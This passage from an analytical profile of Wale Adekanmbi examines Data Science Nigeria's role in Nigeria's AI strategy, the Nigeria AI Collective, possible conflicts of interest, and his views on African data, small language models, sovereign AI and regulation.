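Luminate has pledged $1.5 million over three years to the Nigeria AI Collective, a network that helps carry out the strategy. The Policy Innovation Centre coordinates the network, and DSN is responsible for startups and innovation. The other partners are Lagos Business School and the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID). The Ford Foundation and the AI Collaborative have also supported the network.

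The most detailed list of what the network has done is in the April 2026 review from NCAIR. These are some of the main activities:

| Activity | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| Meeting to launch the network and present the strategy, April 2025 | Over 75 leaders |
| Online seminar on AI in health | 220 participants |
| Videos on AI for business leaders | Over 20,000 views |
| Monthly digest | Six issues |
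| Lagos Business School's survey of attitudes to AI | 500 respondents |
| CJID's training for journalists and lecturers | Over 120 people |

The network also held a workshop for civil society groups, set up a public online library of Nigerian AI projects and ran a pavilion at the India AI Summit.

DSN's area is harder to judge. At the 2025 data conference DataFest Africa, the Collective announced a national hackathon using 3,000 hours of Nigerian-language data and invited startups to join a mentoring community, according to Tech Economy. Both could help young companies, but NCAIR does not report how many startups joined or whether any found customers or investors as a result. It reports that the number of active AI startups in Nigeria has grown 3.4 times to over 120, which implies about 35 at the start, but it doesn't tie this growth to the Collective.

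The pledge averages $500,000 a year. A few events, some videos and a survey would be a modest return on that, but the list may be incomplete, and the contacts people make through a network are hard to count.

Adekanmbi also has a possible conflict of interest, because he coordinates the Collective's work with startups while running one himself, EqualyzAI. There is no evidence that he has favoured his own company, but if the Collective gives startups data, money or introductions, it should publish how it chooses which ones to help.

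### Work for regulators and state governments

The Gates Foundation gave DSN a grant for an AI governance framework in November 2024. The foundation also supported the STANDARD framework, an online guide that DSN built for Lagos State. Organisations can use it to assess their AI systems on transparency, accountability, risk and data. The grant may have paid for some of this work, but NCAIR gives no budget for the guide.

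NCAIR also doesn't explain how the guide scores a system. Tools like this are often questionnaires in which someone answers questions, such as whether people can appeal against a decision, and the software adds up the points. If the Lagos guide works this way and nobody checks the answers, an organisation could score highly just by giving the expected answers. These details matter beyond Lagos because the national strategy proposes a similar assessment for AI projects before launch.

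With Microsoft's support, DSN has also trained staff at the Nigeria Data Protection Commission in AI, data governance and privacy. The programme included practical work and international certificates. NCAIR doesn't say how many people were trained.

The commission matters more while Nigeria has no AI law. *Making AI Accountable Data Protection Pathways In Nigeria's National AI Strategy* (2026), by the law firm Streamsowers & Köhn, presents data protection as a way to hold AI users to account. A regulator that understands AI should be better at this job. But Microsoft handles large amounts of personal data, and DSN collects recordings of people's voices, so both have an interest in how the commission applies the rules. It would be safer for the commission to get some of its training from people it doesn't regulate.

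DSN has also built AI systems for three other states:

- **Kaduna:** Ask Kaduna is meant to help residents deal with the state government and use public services.
- **Kano:** KanGen is meant to support digital services and the work of government.
- **Edo:** EdoDiDA lets residents and officials ask questions about government data in ordinary language. It also handles secure digital certificates.

The Gates Foundation supported the Kaduna and Kano systems. NCAIR calls both large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. They are more likely applications built on existing models, because neither is on NCAIR's list of six language models developed in Nigeria. That would be a sensible choice, since training a new model is expensive and a state government mainly needs accurate answers about its own services.

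NCAIR gives no figures for how many people use these systems or how often the answers are right. Accuracy is especially important because a wrong answer about a benefit or a deadline could cost someone money. A state could check accuracy cheaply by having officials mark a few hundred answers each month.

DSN is also a partner in a programme that helps startups build services for poorer communities in Lagos, Kaduna, Kano and Gombe. The technology hub CcHUB leads the programme, again with Gates Foundation support.

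### The two-year review

Much of the information about DSN's policy work comes from the review that NCAIR published in April 2026, which DSN's own people helped write. Adekanmbi led its content and wrote the preface, DSN's Oluwaseun Nifemi led the research and documentation, and Ajala was the lead technical editor. Adekanmbi's positions at DSN, EqualyzAI and the Collective are listed under his preface, but the credits do not mention that Nifemi works for DSN.

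More than a dozen of the review's entries cover projects or achievements of DSN and EqualyzAI, including the bootcamp, DeepTech_Ready, the research prizes, the speech data and the state systems. A survey of Nigerian AI would be odd without these, and most of the review is about other organisations. For example, the Nigerian company Awarri built N-ATLAS, the government-backed language model that the review presents as a major milestone. Still, DSN's staff were helping to decide which of their own projects counted as national progress and how to describe them.

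The review includes some caveats about cause and effect. Adekanmbi wrote that including a project was "not intended to suggest direct causality", and Tijani made the same point in his message. They were right to be cautious, because DSN was running its bootcamp by 2019 and Tijani was already citing the government's AI research grants when he announced the April 2024 workshop. The two years the review covers start from that workshop, before the strategy had been drafted. The final strategy was only seven months old when the review came out, which left very little time for the "ecosystem impact" in the review's subtitle.

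The review reports more than $1.6 billion of investment in data centres, but the three centres it gives prices for add up to $507 million. It also says that Nigeria went from no peer-reviewed AI papers to 20 in the 18 months to August 2025. That can't be right as it stands, because Adekanmbi alone has workshop papers going back to 2021, so the figure presumably comes from a narrower count.

The review is useful as a directory of projects but is not an independent assessment of the strategy. As of late April 2026, the OECD's entry listed an evaluation as planned but not yet carried out.

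## What does Adekanmbi say about developing and governing AI in Africa?

Adekanmbi wants Africans to build AI for themselves by collecting their own data, training small models that run on cheap devices, and writing rules for AI as they develop it. He has made parts of this argument since 2019, mostly in short interviews, talks and joint statements with partners. For many of the talks, the only record is a summary by DSN. His case for collecting African data is strong, but his call for African-led AI is harder to reconcile with how much DSN and EqualyzAI rely on American companies and foundations.

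### Collecting African data

Adekanmbi complained to TechCabal in 2019 about "AI-powered discrimination", meaning racial bias in AI systems. Google, IBM and Microsoft had released tools for testing whether systems were fair, but he thought it was more important for Africans to be represented in the data. He argued that nobody should wait for Nigerian data to appear, because "somebody's got to collect it". DSN had built an app to collect it.

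A fairness test can show that a speech system makes mistakes with Yoruba speakers, but engineers can't do much to fix it without recordings of Yoruba. By autumn 2025, EqualyzAI had over 900 hours of audio in Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English and more than 10,000 paid contributors, according to TechCabal. That averages about five minutes per contributor if they all recorded something.

People at an EqualyzAI event in February 2025 asked how the company would keep its data accurate and free of discrimination against women and minorities. Adekanmbi replied that expert linguists review it in two stages, according to TechCabal's *International mother language day* (2025). Linguists can correct a bad translation or remove an insult, but they can't make up for people who were never recorded, such as older women in villages. EqualyzAI would need to publish the age, sex and dialect of its contributors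 to show that it had avoided this problem.

Collecting new data also doesn't open up the data Nigeria already has. Eleanya (2026) warned in *Government data silos threaten Nigeria’s AI ambitions* that the country's AI plans could fail early if government bodies keep their data separate. Adekanmbi would probably agree. According to Data Science Nigeria (DSN), he called for open and ethical access to data during a panel at the Art of Technology conference in Lagos. In Edo State, for example, DSN put data from several ministries on one platform.

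EqualyzAI, however, describes its datasets as proprietary. The company needs something to sell, but other African developers may then have to collect similar recordings themselves. Adekanmbi could reduce this conflict by releasing older recordings for free, if the speakers had agreed to it.

### Small models for weak infrastructure

Adekanmbi doesn't think Africa has to wait for better electricity, internet and data centres. In the *Nature* article *Why AI might be a game-changer for Africa* (Nuwer, 2024), he said that DSN tries to show it can bring AI to "everyone, everywhere" despite "infrastructural gaps", and that Africans already had the talent and the raw data.

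Adekanmbi's main technical proposal is small language models. He and Ife Adebara argued for them in a white paper that EqualyzAI released in early 2025. DSN lists the paper with its own research, under a different title from the one EqualyzAI used at launch.

A language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and stores what it learns as numbers called parameters. According to World Economic Forum figures quoted by BusinessDay, small models have from tens of millions to just under 30 billion parameters, while a large one such as GPT-4 can have more than 175 billion. At two bytes each, which is common, 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes, far more than a phone or ordinary laptop can hold in memory. A model with 400 million parameters takes up 0.8 gigabytes.

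Adekanmbi and Adebara argue that small models need less computing power, so governments and small businesses can afford them. The models can run on phones, which most Nigerians use to go online, and can work offline. They are also cheaper to adapt, so developers can train one on local conversations about a single subject, such as loans or pregnancy.

EqualyzAI has built products of this kind. At the February 2025 event, its staff showed Google Translate losing the meaning of a conversation about money, while their own model, AfroSLM, translated it well. They also showed Honey, a chatbot for questions about pregnancy and reproductive health, handling local slang better than ChatGPT. The company presumably chose these examples, so they are weak evidence. A better test would use several hundred questions written by outsiders. Honey runs on WhatsApp, so its users still need an internet connection.

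The World Economic Forum objects that small models handle complex language less well, make more mistakes on difficult tasks and have a narrow scope. Olivia Shone of Microsoft, also quoted by BusinessDay, said they sometimes have deeper expertise in a specialised field but can be less accurate on broad questions. Adekanmbi partly allows for this by proposing models for particular jobs. But people don't keep to one subject. A woman who asks a pregnancy chatbot about a headache may have a dangerous complication that a narrowly trained model could miss.

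Making a model smaller doesn't add support for African languages. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (2025) compared six large models, eight small ones and six specialised small ones. Together they supported 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages, and only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had consistent coverage. Nigeria's three largest languages, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, did not. This supports Adekanmbi's argument about data more than his argument about model size.

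Others agree with Adekanmbi about small models. Kashifu Inuwa, head of the technology agency NITDA, argued in TechCabal's *NITDA chief backs small language models for Africa’s AI leap* (2025) that Africa should concentrate on talent and small models instead of trying to catch up in huge infrastructure. The World Bank's *People Skills and Digital Innovation for Jobs in Africa* (2026) describes many countries turning to "Small AI", affordable applications that run on everyday devices.

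EqualyzAI went too far, though, when it claimed in April 2025 to have built the "world's first" AI models designed from the start around African languages (ITWeb, *Nigerian start-up equalyz AI aims to bridge the AI divide*). *InkubaLM* (Tonja, Dossou and colleagues, 2024) had already presented a 400-million-parameter model for African languages, built at the South African company Lelapa AI. In a later contest to shrink that model, a South African entrant cut it to 40 million parameters, according to Lelapa AI's *Africa’s First Multilingual Small Language Model (SLM) Gets Even Smaller*.

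### African-led AI with foreign partners

In his introduction to DSN's 2024/25 annual report, Adekanmbi wrote of an Africa that "does not just consume AI but defines its global future". He had said that February that EqualyzAI wanted to empower people "so that we don't suffer another form of colonialism".

Abejide Ade-Ibijola, a professor of AI at Johannesburg Business School, has a more modest aim for Africa than Adekanmbi, though he wasn't responding to him. In TechCabal's *We need to focus on catching up rather than leading* (2025), he also warned that AI could widen the inequalities it is supposed to reduce. Ade-Ibijola is right to focus on catching up in AI as a whole, since Africa has only about 2.5% of the world market. There is a better case for Adekanmbi's ambition in African speech and language, where local researchers have access to speakers and knowledge that foreign companies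 lack.

Adekanmbi also supports "sovereign AI", the idea that a country should build and govern its own AI systems and control the data and infrastructure behind them. He told TechCabal in 2025 that a country could "begin to talk about" this once it was building talent and infrastructure, and he thought Nigeria was doing both.

His own organisations are far from that kind of independence. DSN gets most of its money from Google.org and the Gates Foundation. uLearn, its software for teachers, runs on Meta's Llama 2 model. EqualyzAI claimed in a press statement to have built African models from the ground up, and in the same statement boasted that Meta had showcased uLearn as a good use of Llama.

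Using Llama is less risky than it may sound because developers can download the model and run it on their own computers, so Meta can't simply switch it off. They still depend on Meta for new versions and must accept its licence. An African company could reasonably start with a foreign model and focus on local data, but it should then be clear about which parts it built.

Foreign companies are also making small models. The Canadian firm Cohere has one called TinyAya, which covers more than 70 languages and runs on a phone, according to ALGERIATECH. If models like this become good at Yoruba and Hausa, Nigerians will benefit, possibly from cheaper AI, but EqualyzAI could lose customers and foreign companies would keep control of the technology.

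Adekanmbi doesn't seem to have addressed this tension directly. He says Africa needs more outside money, and told TechCabal that the continent "needs the right level of investment". One reason for taking foreign money is that little local money is available. Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, a consultant who worked on Guinea's AI strategy, complained in Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground* (2026) that African digital strategies remain underfunded and that the continent could end up testing other people's AI.

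DSN has looked for alternatives. In April 2025 it took officials from Lagos, Kaduna and Kano to Singapore to study SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages built by Singapore's national AI programme. It is also working with Alex Tsado on a fund for African-led AI. But both efforts have involved American donors. The Gates Foundation supported the Singapore trip, and DSN presented the fund to the MacArthur Foundation at a meeting about possible funding. A useful way to judge DSN's independence would be to ask whether it could keep its main projects going for a year or two if its largest funder left.

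### Training and jobs

When Microsoft reported on its Nigerian training programme in December 2025, Adekanmbi said that AI readiness required "coordinated investment" in government, developers, educators and communities. The idea is that training one group achieves little if the others can't use or support its work. For example, a good tool for schools will go unused if teachers don't understand it.

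Tech Economy's *Microsoft Upskills 350,000 Nigerians in AI, Plans to Expand Training* (2025) reports that the programme trained 99 public sector leaders and about 1,600 developers, and that more than 235,000 people took part in a week of workshops and other events. It gives no figure for teachers. Microsoft's pledge comes to about a dollar for each person it hopes to train. That can pay for an online introduction, but the broad investment Adekanmbi describes would need much more money from the government or other donors.

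Adekanmbi is publicly hopeful about AI's effect on jobs. He told TechCabal in 2025 that AI should be "an equalizer" that creates wealth and balances opportunities. Early that year, he took part in *Africa, Which Way Employment?*, a University of Oxford podcast. DSN's summary of the episode covers training workers for an economy with more AI and encouraging new businesses, but doesn't quote him or include any estimate from him of how many jobs AI will create or destroy.

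Nthanda Maduwi, who runs the Ntha Foundation, has been blunter about job losses. She suggested in Africa Renewal's *Africa and artificial intelligence* that losing some jobs might be good for Africa, because many of them involve clerical work such as writing reports for donors. Her argument depends on displaced workers finding something better to do, and the training Adekanmbi emphasizes helps with that only if employers are hiring.

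### Regulation

Adekanmbi said at the Art of Technology conference that "innovation and regulation must go hand in hand at all times." DSN's summary also compares AI to vaccines, which doctors keep giving despite side effects while managing the risks. The comparison supports stricter rules than he may have intended, since regulators normally require trials before a vaccine goes on sale. Nigeria has no law requiring equivalent trials for AI.

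Maduwi disagrees about timing. She argued against rushing "to regulate what we have not created or do not understand", partly because she thought the rules would be written to attract donors. Bosun Tijani replied on the same occasion that regulation was necessary, which is closer to Adekanmbi's view. Maduwi's warning is fair for Nigeria, where foreign donors have paid for some of the work on AI governance, including DSN's. But it is a better argument against copying foreign rules than against dealing with harms that Nigerians already understand.

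Adekanmbi told TechCabal in 2025 that if software can copy a person's voice, "we need to have policy frameworks" to avoid some of the risks. He didn't say what the rules should be, but two obvious ones would be to ban cloning a person's voice without permission and to require companies to keep recordings secure. Such rules would affect his own organisations, which hold thousands of hours of recorded speech.

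### Advisory posts and AI safety

Data Science Nigeria's *Our Founder* lists Adekanmbi as a member of Meta's GenAI Community Panel, Lagos State's innovation and research council, a national expert group on AI policy, and a group run by GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, on AI for development in Africa. These advisory posts give him a chance to argue for African languages and users. The Meta seat also adds to his ties with a company whose products African governments may want to regulate. DSN doesn't say whether he is paid for that seat or what advice he has given.

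He has also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do, the risks it poses and how to reduce them. The countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the review, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Adekanmbi was a senior adviser to the first full edition, published in January 2025 (Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025). He was probably involved earlier, because DSN describes his appointment using the title of the May 2024 interim report. He is not on the list of senior advisers for the second edition, published in February 2026.

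Senior advisers comment on drafts that a separate group writes. About 100 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, and its conclusions do not necessarily reflect the personal views of any one of them. DSN says its contribution brought African perspectives "to the forefront", but there is no public record of which comments were Adekanmbi's.

Adekanmbi did not represent Nigeria in the *International AI Safety Report*. Each participating country could nominate someone to a separate advisory panel, and Nigeria chose Olubunmi Ajala, according to the official list of panel members. Ajala, who now heads NCAIR, was then an adviser to Tijani. Rwanda and Kenya also had nominees, so Adekanmbi was one of several Africans involved.

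The report covers severe risks, including the possibility that people could lose control of advanced AI systems. Adekanmbi doesn't seem to have given his own view on this. He came closest in the 2025 TechCabal interview, where he raised deepfakes and the use of AI as a weapon, and gave voice cloning as his only example.
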